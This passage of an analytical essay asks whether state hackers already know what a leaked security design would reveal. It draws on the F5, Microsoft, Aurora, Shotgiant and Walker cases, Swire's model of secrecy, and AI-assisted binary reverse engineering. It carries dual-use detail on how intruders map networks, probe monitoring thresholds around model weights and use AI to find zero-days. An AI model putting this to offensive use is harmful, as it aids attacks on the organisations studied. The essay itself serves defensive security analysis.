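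Legitimate researchers also keep finding serious flaws in BIG-IP. The Hacker News' *F5 Warns 6 Critical BIG-IP Flaws Can Crash Traffic in Specific Setups* (2026) reports that F5 disclosed six critical flaws on 18 November, four reported by Sina Kheirkhah of the security company watchTowr and two found by F5 itself. F5 did not report any attacks that used them. Kheirkhah presumably worked without the stolen code, so a new attack on BIG-IP is not much evidence that the attacker had that code. It is not publicly known whether these flaws are older than the theft or whether they lie in the stolen portions of the code. If both are true, the thieves had a long head start on Kheirkhah.

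Between the disclosure and late 2026, attackers exploited at least two serious BIG-IP flaws, and nobody published evidence that either attack depended on the stolen material. The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because a state that finds a good zero-day in stolen code may keep it secret for years and use it against only a handful of targets.

### Microsoft, Google, Huawei and the BRICKSTORM campaign

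The F5 hackers reached the systems where engineers build the product. The Russian hackers who broke into Microsoft in 2020 and 2021 got less than the phrase "accessed source code" implies. Microsoft said in its final account, in February 2021, that they had first opened a source file in late November 2020 and had kept trying to get in until early January. In nearly all the repositories (stores of code for a project) they reached, they viewed only a few files, which they had found by searching. They downloaded code for only some components of Azure, Intune and Exchange, from a small number of repositories. They did not reach all the repositories for any single product.

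Microsoft added that the hackers' search terms suggested they were looking for embedded secrets. Someone who searches a million files for the word "password" learns little about how Exchange works, so it would be a mistake to assume from such an intrusion that Russia already knows a lot about Microsoft's products in general.

The Exchange download is also odd because Microsoft offers to show Exchange's source code to member governments, and Russia had been a member for years. The American government attributes the intrusion to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, whereas Microsoft dealt with Atlas and the FSB. Perhaps the SVR could not use another agency's reading rights, wanted newer code, or came across Exchange while looking for passwords. The first explanation would mean that prior knowledge has to be estimated for each agency rather than for Russia as a whole.

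In January 2010 Google disclosed the attack known as Operation Aurora. It said that the attack came from China and had resulted in the theft of intellectual property, and that at least twenty other large companies had been targets. That April The New York Times reported, citing a person with direct knowledge of the investigation, that the intruders had taken the source code of a security control called Gaia, which let people sign in to Google's services with one password. They did not appear to have taken users' passwords.

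An attacker with Gaia's code could look for a mistake in how it checked logins, and such a mistake might have opened millions of accounts. The case is about as close as any public one comes to the theft of a large technology company's security architecture. Google could change the system, and according to the newspaper it soon began making significant changes to the security of its networks. Each change to the system would have made the stolen copy less accurate. The code may not have been the main purpose of the attack, since Google believed the primary goal was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists.

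Western services steal source code as well. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel published details of Shotgiant, a US National Security Agency (NSA) operation against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The details came from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters and copied email, a customer list and, according to Der Spiegel, the source code of individual products. It wanted to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military and how to exploit Huawei's equipment in other countries that bought it. Nothing in the published documents suggests that the NSA had the code for all of Huawei's products.

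Shotgiant is unusually good evidence for the use premise, that attackers have used their ways in on a given target, because it comes from the NSA's own files. It is also evidence against the view that top-tier attackers get everything they want by studying products from outside. The NSA could buy Huawei's equipment and has some of the best reverse engineers in the world, but it still took the code when it could.

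The most recent campaign is named after BRICKSTORM, a program that gives hackers a hidden way back into a network. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) at Google report that the company's investigators have responded since March 2025 to intrusions at US law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. They thought some of the stolen data could help hackers develop zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group later said that the hackers, whom it links to China, had targeted intellectual property "potentially including source code and proprietary development documents". John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, was more definite, telling CyberScoop that the hackers were going through companies' source code to find new zero-days.

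Google has not published which victims lost code or how much, so some companies in the campaign may have lost none. F5 may be the best-documented victim. Claims Journal's sources say the intruders at F5 used BRICKSTORM, malware that Google connects with a suspected Chinese group called UNC5221. Lowenstein Sandler attributes the F5 theft to the same group.

### The Walker ring and the KW-7

An employee can copy things that no hacker can reach, such as papers in a locked room. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1967 and offered to sell secrets. He went on selling them for more than 17 years, later with help from a friend, his brother and his son, until the FBI arrested him in May 1985. The secrets included those of the KW-7, a machine that encrypted teleprinter messages for the American armed forces and their allies.

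In this case, the value of the design can be separated from the value of its keys. The KW-7 was a stream cipher, which used a key to produce a long stream of apparently random characters and combined them with the message one by one. In a simplified version with letters, if the message has an M and the stream has a 5, the machine moves five places along the alphabet and sends an R. A second machine with the same key produces the same 5 and moves back to M. Anyone who intercepts the R without the key cannot tell which letter it started as.

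According to Crypto Museum's *KW-7*, an operator set the key on the original version by connecting 30 cables to 30 sockets in an order that usually changed once a day. There were 30 × 29 × … × 1, or about 2.7 × 10³², possible arrangements. The machine also added a random element at the start of each message so that two messages on the same day did not use the same stream.

The Soviet Union probably learned the design early. On 23 January 1968 North Korea captured an American spy ship, the USS Pueblo, with KW-7 machines aboard, and historians generally believe that Soviet experts got to examine its equipment. A captured KW-7 would have let them see how the machine produced its stream, look for a weakness in the method and build working copies. But they would still not have known how the Navy had arranged the cables on a given day. Even a modern computer that tried a trillion arrangements per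 second would need about eight trillion years to try them all. Understanding the machine would therefore not have let the experts read its messages unless they found a shortcut in the design.

Walker supplied the missing key lists, which told operators how to arrange the cables each day. He photographed them and handed over the film every few months. The Soviet Union could record encrypted radio messages in the meantime and read them when the film arrived. A key list alone would have been almost as useless as a machine alone, because an instruction like "cable 1 to socket 17" doesn't help someone who doesn't know what the cable does. Together they gave the Soviet Union everything the intended recipient had.

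A daily key opened one day's messages on the networks that used it, so Walker had to keep delivering keys. Knowledge of the design stayed useful until the next modification, but Crypto Museum notes that the NSA modified the KW-7 several times, particularly the part that produced the stream. In the late 1970s some machines got a card reader that made them incompatible with the older ones, so a machine captured in 1968 would not have been enough to read their messages.

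The ring also sold technical manuals, which could fill that gap. After the NSA declassified a repair manual for the KW-7, an enthusiast named John Savard reconstructed, with reasonable certainty, the circuit that produced the stream. He relied on the manual's written description because its block diagram was barely readable.

The most capable attackers may therefore have already known the KW-7's design after 1968, but the United States still lost a great deal when the keys got out. A leak that contains embedded secrets can harm the owner even if every serious enemy has had the design for years. Walker's keys would have been much less useful to a buyer who didn't have the design. Similarly, if an organisation's architecture leaks today, a password leaked next year may do more damage.

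### Why states steal what they are said to have

Hackers broke into F5, stayed until August 2025 and stole BIG-IP source code. If Chinese intelligence already had that code in 2023, the break-in is hard to explain. A theft like this suggests that the thief lacked the material and thought it worth having, which contradicts the argument that such attackers have nothing to learn.

The inference also depends on the date. If someone had published the BIG-IP code in 2022, the reply "China has it already" would probably have been false, and the publication would have saved China's hackers a great deal of trouble. By November 2025 the reply would have been true, but only of one group of hackers and the portions they had copied. It would not have been evidence about Russia, or about criminals, who as far as anyone knows have never seen the code. The hackers stole it from F5 quietly, and nobody has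 put it online.

There are several ways in which a state might steal something that it already has, or doesn't much want:

- Its copy may be out of date, in which case it wants the changes rather than the whole.
- A different agency may hold the first copy and refuse to share it.
- The thieves may have come for something else, such as email or passwords, and taken the code because it was there.

The first two possibilities do little to support the argument, because a service with an old copy, or with no access to a rival's copy, would still learn from a leak. The third weakens the inference more. It fits Aurora and the Microsoft intrusion fairly well, and Shotgiant in part. It fits F5 less well, because the hackers there took code and engineering notes from the systems where F5 develops BIG-IP, although they may also have wanted the customer files.

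Effort is also a poor measure of how much a thief values something. The F5 hackers spent more than a year inside the company, but by all accounts they spent most of it waiting, which takes little effort. RAND's point that a further attack requires few additional resources from a state that has already built its tools applies here too. An agency might take a company's code just in case it proved useful one day. The Walker operation was large and expensive, but it mostly shows how much the Soviet Union wanted keys. A buyer that already had the machine would be expected to keep buying keys, as the Soviet Union did for 17 years.

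Documents from Soviet allies suggest that the capture of the Pueblo took Moscow by surprise. Some writers have suggested that Moscow arranged the capture because it had Walker's first keys but lacked the design of the machine they worked with. The evidence for this is mainly the timing.

The F5 theft is the strongest of these cases against the argument, and the Microsoft intrusion is the weakest. It seems more likely than not that states learn something new when they break into development systems.

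### Thefts that nobody has discovered

All of these cases are public because something went wrong for the thief. F5, Google and Microsoft found their intruders, the FBI caught Walker after his former wife reported him, and Snowden exposed Shotgiant. A theft that stayed secret would not appear in this section, and the best intelligence services presumably carry out more of those than others do. The public record therefore undercounts thefts and may overrepresent clumsy ones.

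The BRICKSTORM hackers make their intrusions harder to detect by deleting their malware. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, told CyberScoop that the malware might have been in a victim's network for a year and a half and then been deleted months before anyone looked. A company that searches its computers and finds nothing can conclude only that the hackers are probably not there now, and if it deletes its logs after a year, it may never know whether they were there before.

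Any estimate of how many companies states have stolen source code from depends heavily on how often companies discover the thefts. Suppose that five of 100 important software companies have discovered such a theft. If companies discover half of all thefts, states have stolen code from about ten of the 100, and the use premise, which requires an actual theft and not just the ability to commit one, is false for most companies. If they discover one in twenty, states have stolen code from all 100, and the premise is true for every company. The five known cases are equally compatible with both rates. Nobody has a good estimate of the rate for software companies or AI developers, and people who say that the strongest services "must" have everything are in effect assuming that it is very low.

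The record also leaves out most failed attempts. Companies rarely announce that a state tried to steal their code and failed, and intelligence services never announce that they gave up. If the NSA tried to break into ten companies like Huawei and succeeded with one, the documents that newspapers chose to publish would probably be about that one. The known cases therefore show that a determined state sometimes succeeds, but not how often.

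## Learning a design without a copy of it

A state that never stole a design may still have worked it out. An analyst can buy a product and study its design for years without the vendor knowing. An intruder can learn the design of a company's own network by looking around after breaking in, but may get caught on the first day.

### Studying a shipped program

A binary lacks most of the names and comments that make source code easy to follow. Analysts use a decompiler to translate the binary back into something like source code, but it cannot restore the missing names and comments. The line `if failed_logins > 5: lock_account()` might come back as `if (v3 > 5) sub_4012A0();`. The rule is still there, but the analyst has to work out from the surrounding code that `v3` counts failed logins and that `sub_4012A0` locks the account. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*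 (2025) notes that decompiled code can remain hard to understand for this reason.

Reverse engineering mainly takes skilled labour. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa et al., 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which 48 people reverse engineered two small programs and earned up to seven points for what they understood. On one program, the ten best performers took 75 minutes on average and scored 6.7, while the ten worst scored 1.7. Commercial programs can be thousands of times larger. In May 2025, *VulBinLLM* described the reverse engineering of binaries as "still primarily driven by highly skilled human experts".

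An analyst who buys the latest version of a product has its current design, which is an advantage over a thief with a two-year-old copy of the source code. But the binary lacks unreleased features, the engineers' notes on unfixed flaws, and any code that runs only on the company's own servers, all of which a thief might find.

Comparing the patched and unpatched versions of a program takes less work but reveals less. Suppose the old version copies a file name into a space with room for 256 characters, and the new version first checks the name's length. An analyst who finds that difference knows where the flaw was and roughly how to trigger it on any machine that still runs the old version. As with a vulnerability report, this knowledge covers one flaw and becomes less useful as customers update.

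The comparison still takes work, partly because Microsoft bundles its fixes into large cumulative updates that lack the details of memory layout an analyst would need (Lee, Kim and Zhang, *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, 2026). AI agents can now do some of this work. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) uses them to reconstruct vulnerabilities from the binary updates of Linux distributions. The AI developer Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model could turn flaws that were known but not yet widely patched into exploits.

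### Joyce on knowing a network better than its owners

Nobody can buy a copy of a company's internal network, so an outsider who wants to know it in detail usually has to get into it. At a security conference in San Francisco in January 2016, Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's top hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, described how the agency does this. Joyce later criticised source code reviews while working at the White House.

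The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) reports that the NSA hacking unit's operations had six stages: reconnaissance, a first break-in, gaining a lasting foothold, installing tools, moving through the network, and collecting data. During reconnaissance, the unit worked out who the key staff were, which email accounts mattered and how far the network extended. Then, Joyce said, "we'll poke and poke and wait and wait until we get in." As a result, he said, the unit often knew a network better than the people who built and ran it.

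This is plausible because an intruder sees the network as it exists, including devices missing from the owner's plans, such as those that staff brought from home or a heating controller that a contractor connected. If a service has already explored a network, a leaked design document might be less accurate than the service's own map.

Joyce's remark is probably the best support from a practitioner for the argument that top-tier attackers already know what a leak would reveal. But the NSA gained that knowledge through long operations against chosen targets. Joyce did not say that the agency knew networks it had never entered, and a leaked description would have saved the unit some work on any network it was still probing and waiting to enter.

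Joyce also called zero-days overrated. He said a persistent state would get into most large corporate networks without one, through known flaws that nobody had fixed or administrators' passwords left in scripts. When NSA teams tested a network and returned two years later, they sometimes found the same problems. If this is right, outsiders tend to overestimate how useful source code is to a state and underestimate how useful it is to know how a particular network is arranged.

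But an agency that keeps a stock of zero-days has an obvious reason to play them down. Hackett (2016) notes in *NSA Top Hacker* that Joyce left out at least one of the unit's formidable techniques, a way of inserting false code into ordinary internet traffic.

### Swire's model of when secrecy helps

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried to explain why soldiers value secrecy when many computer security experts dismiss it. In the draft paper *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), the usefulness of hiding a defence depends on three things:

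1. How many times attackers can try.
2. How much they learn from each attempt.
3. How far they share what they learn.

Swire's standard example is a pit covered with leaves. It works well against the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it, or watches a companion fall in, will walk around it next time. Hiding the pit is therefore most useful when every attack resembles a first attack. A defender can recreate that situation by filling in old pits and digging new ones, much as an organisation changes its passwords.

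Another of Swire's examples shows how much the number of attempts matters. Suppose a defence has twelve ways in and the defender has set traps on eleven. If the defence is part of a mass-market program, the attacker can try each way on a private copy without the program's maker finding out. This takes six or seven attempts on average and never more than twelve. A leaked map of the traps would save the attacker those few attempts.

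Now suppose that the twelve ways lead into a guarded facility, and that the guards have an even chance of noticing each failed attempt and stop the attack when they do. An attacker who tries the ways in random order has about a 17 percent chance of getting in before the guards notice. If the guards notice one failure in five, the chance rises to 39 percent. A leaked map raises it to 100 percent in both cases, unless the defender has moved the traps. The same document can therefore help one attacker only slightly but be decisive for another who is equally skilled.

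Real systems often fall between the mass-market program and the guarded facility. Swire places firewalls, which filter traffic between a company's network and the internet, near the mass-market program. A hacker can send thousands of probes from anywhere in the world at almost no cost, and when Swire wrote, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks on its computers a month. The electric grid is closer to the guarded facility. An attacker may need to knock out several control centres in a particular order and cannot rehearse the whole attack, so probing one part would not reveal how the rest would respond.

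Attackers generally learn about a secret defense by attacking it repeatedly, but surveillance is an exception. A trespasser finds a hidden pit by falling into it but can walk past a hidden camera without learning anything. Swire therefore thought that the case for publishing firewall designs did not extend to intrusion detection systems.

The third factor, sharing, distinguishes the most capable attackers from ordinary ones. Swire thought that a defender facing a determined and resourceful enemy, as in wartime, should assume that the enemy knows about any known flaw. Like Kerckhoffs's principle, this is advice to defenders, not evidence of what a given enemy knows. The security experts Swire interviewed thought that knowledge often spread surprisingly slowly among ordinary attackers. Many of them followed step-by-step scripts and were stuck if one step failed.

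### Aitel's and Shostack's objections

Swire posted a revised version to the Full Disclosure mailing list in 2004. Swire had already argued in the 2001 draft that openness can improve a defence over time, because designers fix the flaws that attackers expose. In the new version, Swire weighed this benefit against the help that disclosure gives attackers (summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*). Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity replied the next morning in *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004). He called the paper "academic fluff" by someone who had never written an exploit, and rejected the practice of drawing conclusions about computers from pits and castles.

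In a passage about the twelve ways in, Swire had written that a hacker with only one copy of a program would not dare to experiment with it, because a trap might freeze it permanently. Aitel singled out this passage, and Swire asked what was wrong with it in *RE: Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004). Aitel answered in *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004) that nobody ever needs more than one copy, because a researcher who controls the computer can return the program to any earlier state and run it again.

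Swire conceded that the example could be better, but replied that an attacker cannot always try again, for instance when the software runs on someone else's system. Swire also pointed out that Aitel's objection was about the number of attempts, which was the paper's main point. Aitel thought this confused two meanings of "attack": analysing a program for flaws, and breaking into a computer on a network.

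Aitel was right about the example, but the two meanings make Swire's model more useful, because only the second kind of attack gives the defender a chance to notice. Aitel acknowledged that web applications were one of the "very few" cases in which researchers study a program they don't host themselves. Such cases are much more common now that companies run so much of their software on their own servers and never ship it.

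Adam Shostack, another security expert, liked the paper but doubted that anyone could apply it reliably. The first problem he raises in *Swire on Disclosure* is that defenders struggle to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt. Those who guess too low make bad decisions because they think an attacker will need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard to make, and named surveillance as the one clear case.

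Shostack's other objection concerns the claim that disclosing a flaw does not help attackers because they already know about it. Swire had compared this claim with the theory that share prices reflect everything investors know. Shostack thought the weaker claim that attackers already know enough would do, but added that it is hard to tell how well the underground market spreads such knowledge. Swire accepted that a hacker may need only enough information to start experimenting, and said that to the extent this was true, there was less reason to keep flaws secret.

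That exchange was about flaws in general, but it also applies to leaked designs. An intelligence service might know enough for its purposes without having the leaked document. Whether it does depends on how easily it could experiment, which is again easier with a shipped program than with a guarded network.

### AI models that analyse binaries

AI has greatly reduced the effort of studying shipped programs since 2025. Doria and colleagues gave nine AI models the same two programs that the 48 people had analysed, and IDA Pro, a professional reverse-engineering tool. Each model analysed each program five times. Three of them (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) were statistically no more than one point worse than the ten best humans on either program, and were much faster.

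| | First program: score out of 7 | First program: time | Second program: score out of 7 | Second program: time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten best humans | 6.7 | 75 minutes | 5.5 | 47 minutes |
| Three best models | 6.6 to 6.8 | 10.5 minutes | 6.0 to 6.2 | 11 minutes |

The researchers then changed the tool to show the models the original source code instead of decompiled code. The three best models gained only 0.27 points on the first program, but this result means little because they already averaged about 6.7 out of 7 and could not have gained more than a third of a point. On the second program, they gained only 0.07 points, although they had almost a full point to gain.

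With source code, the models did read less, looking at 65 percent of the first program's functions rather than 89 percent, and at 33 percent of the second's rather than 73 percent. This difference might matter more for larger software. In a sample of real Windows applications, 39 percent had decompiled code too long for even a model with room for a million tokens (pieces of text) to take in at once. The models may also have seen the two programs in training, because both were public.

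Newer models are better at reverse-engineering software. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) cites OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test built from private programs. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88 percent of the challenges on the first attempt and 99 percent within four attempts, compared with 56 and 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Lee and colleagues built an AI agent called SLYP to find flaws in Windows, which is a different task from understanding how a program works. They gave it 20 Windows components that let ordinary programs send requests to more privileged ones. SLYP looked for errors that occur when two requests use the same memory at the same time. The components had 379 functions that outside programs could call, and the researchers had confirmed that 64 of those functions were vulnerable.

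In the best of three runs on each component, SLYP found all 64 with either model, raising two false alarms with GPT-5.4 and four with Claude Opus 4.6. A run took about 35 minutes per component with GPT-5.4 and 14 with Claude Opus 4.6. The best conventional tool found 35 and raised 216 false alarms. Over the whole project, SLYP found 39 zero-days in Windows, for which Microsoft paid $203,000 in rewards.

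The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the list of 64 leaves out any flaw that everyone missed. It includes only flaws that AI agents found and the researchers confirmed, plus some that other people reported. SLYP also used files that Microsoft publishes to help developers find bugs, and these restore some of the information that a binary normally lacks. But the 39 zero-days are real, and three university researchers found them without the source code that Microsoft shows to governments.

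The tools are easy to get. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes a free project that connects coding agents to reverse-engineering tools and has more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Zorz's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) reports that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for the messaging program Slack and for Apple's Finder from their binaries and the vendors' documents. Xint's sales page *Binary Analysis* offers an AI-led analysis of one binary, checked by a human expert, in a week for $10,000, which is the entire budget of an OC2 operation on RAND's scale.

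Source code still helps a model find flaws. The security company XBOW (2026), which tested Mythos Preview before its release, found it much better than earlier models at spotting possible vulnerabilities, "especially when source code is available". Neither Lee and colleagues nor Doria and colleagues measured how many more flaws a model would find in a large product with the source code. AI has probably reduced the advantage of having a shipped program's source code by a lot, but not eliminated it. The NSA once thought Huawei's code worth stealing even though it could buy the equipment, and might find the theft less worthwhile today.

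This makes it more plausible that the most capable attackers already understand a shipped program when its source code leaks. It also weakens the premise that less capable attackers don't, since they can use many of the same models. AI can also help them read the leaked code.

### Shipped products and internal systems

Most of this evidence concerns software that anyone can obtain. In the mailing-list argument over Swire's paper, Barry Fitzgerald said that when advocates of open source call for disclosure, they mean programs that people distribute, not specialised infrastructure such as a corporate network, whose owner has no obligation to explain it to anyone.

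An AI developer's security architecture is infrastructure of this kind. It exists in one place, its owner runs it, and an attacker cannot restore it to an earlier state after a mistake. Studying it also brings a smaller reward, because a map of one company's network is useful only against that company. A flaw in Windows is useful against a vast number of targets, since more than 1.4 billion devices run Windows each month, according to a Microsoft figure cited by Lee and colleagues. A state has good reason to study Windows even without a particular victim in mind, but it would have to choose to map a given AI developer.

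The evidence from Windows does apply to the parts of the architecture that the developer buys. Its staff may use Windows laptops, log in through a commercial gateway and store files with a large cloud provider. An attacker can study many of these products at home and arrive with a zero-day in one of them. But studying the products doesn't reveal how the developer has configured and connected them, such as which accounts can reach the model weights or whether a second person has to approve a download.

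AI may also make it easier to learn a design without a copy of it. Britain's AI Security Institute reports a significant improvement on simulations of multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A faster intruder would give defenders less time to react. But an intruder who fails in a guarded network may not get another attempt, whereas researchers can restart a simulation.

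Monitoring is probably the hardest part of an architecture to learn by exploring. An intruder who tries to reach the model weights can discover that they sit behind a gateway. But to learn how large a transfer sets off the alarm, the intruder would have to risk setting it off, recruit someone who knows the threshold, or find it in a document.

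## How complete and current a state's knowledge is

An intelligence service that has read or stolen a company's code, or explored its network, may still not know what a new leak would show. It may have seen only part of the material, the company may have changed the material since, or the service may not have had time to study it. Rival services that never had that access don't benefit from what it learned.

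### Partial copies and the Huawei centre

Thieves often get only part of what they want. The intruders at F5 took portions of the BIG-IP code, and those at Microsoft viewed only a few files in most of the repositories they reached. Part of a program reveals something about the rest. If the stolen code for a login page calls a function named `check_risk_score()`, the thief learns that the company scores logins for risk. A leak of the function's own code would also show what raises the score.

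Even someone with permission to read the code may have the wrong version. Few people who inspect foreign code are likely to have had better conditions than the staff of Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC). The centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine the equipment Huawei sells to British telephone companies. Huawei owns it, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approves its programme of work. Staff need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and Huawei has to send them the software and hardware they ask for.

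The centre was still finding flaws after ten years. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, in 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed-access products, which connect homes and offices to the network. The centre blamed particularly poor code in the parts that handle messages from users, and Huawei then rewrote some of that code. The board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering during 2020. These discoveries show that a state can have access to a company's code for years and still have much to learn about it, although some of the flawed code may have been new rather than overlooked by the staff.

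For much of that time, the centre also could not confirm that the code it was reviewing was the code in use. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* explains that Huawei could in theory have submitted a clean version for review and shipped one with a back door. The same hardware also ran different versions of the software in different parts of a network, and some versions lacked fixes that others had.

The natural way to check that source code matches the binary in the equipment is to build the program from that code and compare the two binaries. They can differ even when the source code is the same, for example because the build process writes the date into the file. The NCSC therefore wanted Huawei to make its builds repeatable, so that the centre could routinely show that the binaries matched, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. In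 2020 Huawei met this standard for eight product builds, and it promised to meet it for all official releases of its carrier products sold in Britain from that December.

A thief has the same problem and no help from the company. Someone who copies code from a development server may have a version that no customer ever received. If the product is on sale, the thief can buy one and compare. But a thief who has stolen a plan of an AI developer's internal network can find out whether the developer followed it only by getting back into the network or asking an insider.

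### Ageing

Suppose a state copied a design once and a fifth of the relevant details change each year. After one year, 80 percent of the copied details are still accurate. After two years, 64 percent are, and after three, about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The rate is only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that every detail is equally likely to change each year. If the company instead changes the same fifth every year, 80 percent of the copied details are still accurate after three years.

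A system's basic structure usually changes more slowly than its configuration. An AI developer might keep its model weights behind the same gateway for five years, while the list of accounts that can use the gateway changes whenever someone joins or leaves. If 5 percent of the structure and half of the configuration change each year, a three-year-old copy of this information would still be accurate for about 86 percent of the structure but only 13 percent of the configuration. An old copy may therefore be enough to plan an attack but not to carry it out.

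A copy that is 51 percent accurate is also less useful than it sounds, because the intelligence service holding it doesn't know which details are out of date. If an attack depends on four details that change independently, the chance that all four are still right is about 7 percent. The service can check them, but each check in a guarded network risks detection. A fresh leak would make the checks unnecessary, so it could help the service even where it only confirmed what the service already had.

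Militaries plan for this kind of decay. In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues at RAND estimated how long a flaw stays usable before the vendor fixes it. They did not know when most flaws had first appeared, so they counted from the last major release before someone discovered the flaw. On average, flaws in desktop software lasted 126 days, while those in companies' networking and email infrastructure lasted 1,115 days. The second figure rests on only ten cases, and a few very old flaws raise it (the median was 510 days). RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost $125 million to $375 million.

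Knowledge of a flaw can also go out of date by accident. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, another RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), describes flaws that disappeared when programmers revised the code for other reasons, without anyone recognising them as security problems. By contrast, Microsoft left Equation Editor unchanged for 17 years, so a copy of its source code from 2001 would still have been current in 2017.

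AI is probably making this kind of knowledge go out of date faster. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which develops Ubuntu Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle because AI finds so many bugs.

All of this applies to a state that copied the material once. A state that still has access to the company's systems, as F5's attackers did until August 2025, can keep its copy up to date.

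### Analysts' time

HCSEC had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year, 24 of them on single products. The pandemic had limited their time in the secure building where they do their core work. Even in a normal year they could not examine all the equipment, so the centre, the NCSC and the telephone companies ranked it by risk. All of that equipment came from one manufacturer and was for use in one country. An intelligence service that steals from hundreds of organisations must leave some of what it takes unread. It would presumably prioritise an AI developer's plans for protecting its model weights, but it might not get to the manual for the developer's visitor badge system.

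Services also set some of their discoveries aside. Vulnerability researchers told Ablon and Bogart about flaws that sit untouched because nobody has a use for them. If the use premise requires usable knowledge, a file nobody has opened shouldn't count.

Reading code takes much less work with AI. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, who say they are "completely overwhelmed" by the results. They have to deal with every serious bug, but an attacker can pick a few good ones. Lack of time is therefore now a weaker reason to think a state hasn't understood the code it holds. It is still a good reason where the material needs human judgement, such as a description of which employees can approve which requests.

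### What one state knows and another doesn't

The most capable attackers are several rival states, and one may know a design that another does not. Suppose four services each have a 50 percent chance of knowing a design, independently of one another. The chance that at least one knows it is 94 percent, but the chance that all four do is 6 percent, and on average two of them would learn something new from a leak. Someone who says after a leak that "the strongest services had it" may mean that at least one did, but the leak taught those services nothing only if all of them did.

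One state's chance of knowing a secret isn't really independent of another's, because a poorly defended company is an easy target for everyone. Allies also share some of what they get, as North Korea apparently did when it let Soviet experts examine the equipment from the Pueblo. Both make it more likely that several states know the same thing. But the United States, Russia and China have strong reasons not to tell one another what they have stolen, since doing so would reveal their methods and help a competitor.

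A small piece of evidence comes from NSA hacking tools published by a group called the Shadow Brokers. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports that only one of five serious flaws in the leak had previously been seen in someone else's attacks. The paper warns against relying on this figure, because nobody outside the NSA knows how much of the agency's stock the leak contained. Another state could also have known about the other four flaws and not disclosed them.

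### How often independent searchers find the same flaw

Researchers have systematically studied how often separate parties find the same flaw, because an agency that finds one has less reason to keep it secret if rivals are likely to find it too.

Ablon and Bogart got their data from a group of vulnerability researchers they code-named BUSBY. Some members had worked for governments, and governments used many of the group's products, so its stock of exploits was a reasonable stand-in for a state's. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, excluding 20 to 30 that were too sensitive. Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76 percent of the flaws in the stock in a typical year, 0.87 percent in a typical 90-day period, and 40 percent over the full 14 years. A flaw stayed out of public knowledge for an average of 6.9 years after BUSBY discovered it.

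Herr and colleagues instead used records of flaws reported to the makers of four widely used programs. They mostly limited these to flaws of high or critical severity, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if a separate party also reported it.

| Program | Period | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
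| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from the corrected version of *What You See Is What You Get*, published in October 2017. Herr and Schneier had acknowledged two mistakes soon after publishing the first version that July. The corrected version leaves out duplicates that came from Google's automatic testing system alone or from one person reporting the same flaw twice, which lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

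The two studies differ mainly in whom they compare. Ablon and Bogart compared one specialised group, which wanted flaws it could use in attacks, with everyone who publishes flaws. The two sides often looked for different things in different ways. Herr and colleagues counted flaws found by any two parties, and many of these parties were searching the same popular programs in the hope of a reward, sometimes with the same tools. The studies also covered different software. About 60 percent of BUSBY's flaws were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's, while Herr and colleagues studied open-source programs.

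Both methods miss some rediscoveries. Hardly anyone reports a flaw again once the software's maker has published a fix, so Herr and colleagues could observe each flaw only for a short time. Records can also be incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Ablon and Bogart's figures leave out anything that another state found and kept secret, which is the overlap that matters most here. They call its size "a big unknown" and admit that using the public as a stand-in for a rival state is a "weak assumption". The flaws known to two intelligence services might overlap more than those known to BUSBY and the public did, because the services want to break into similar targets and hire similar people.

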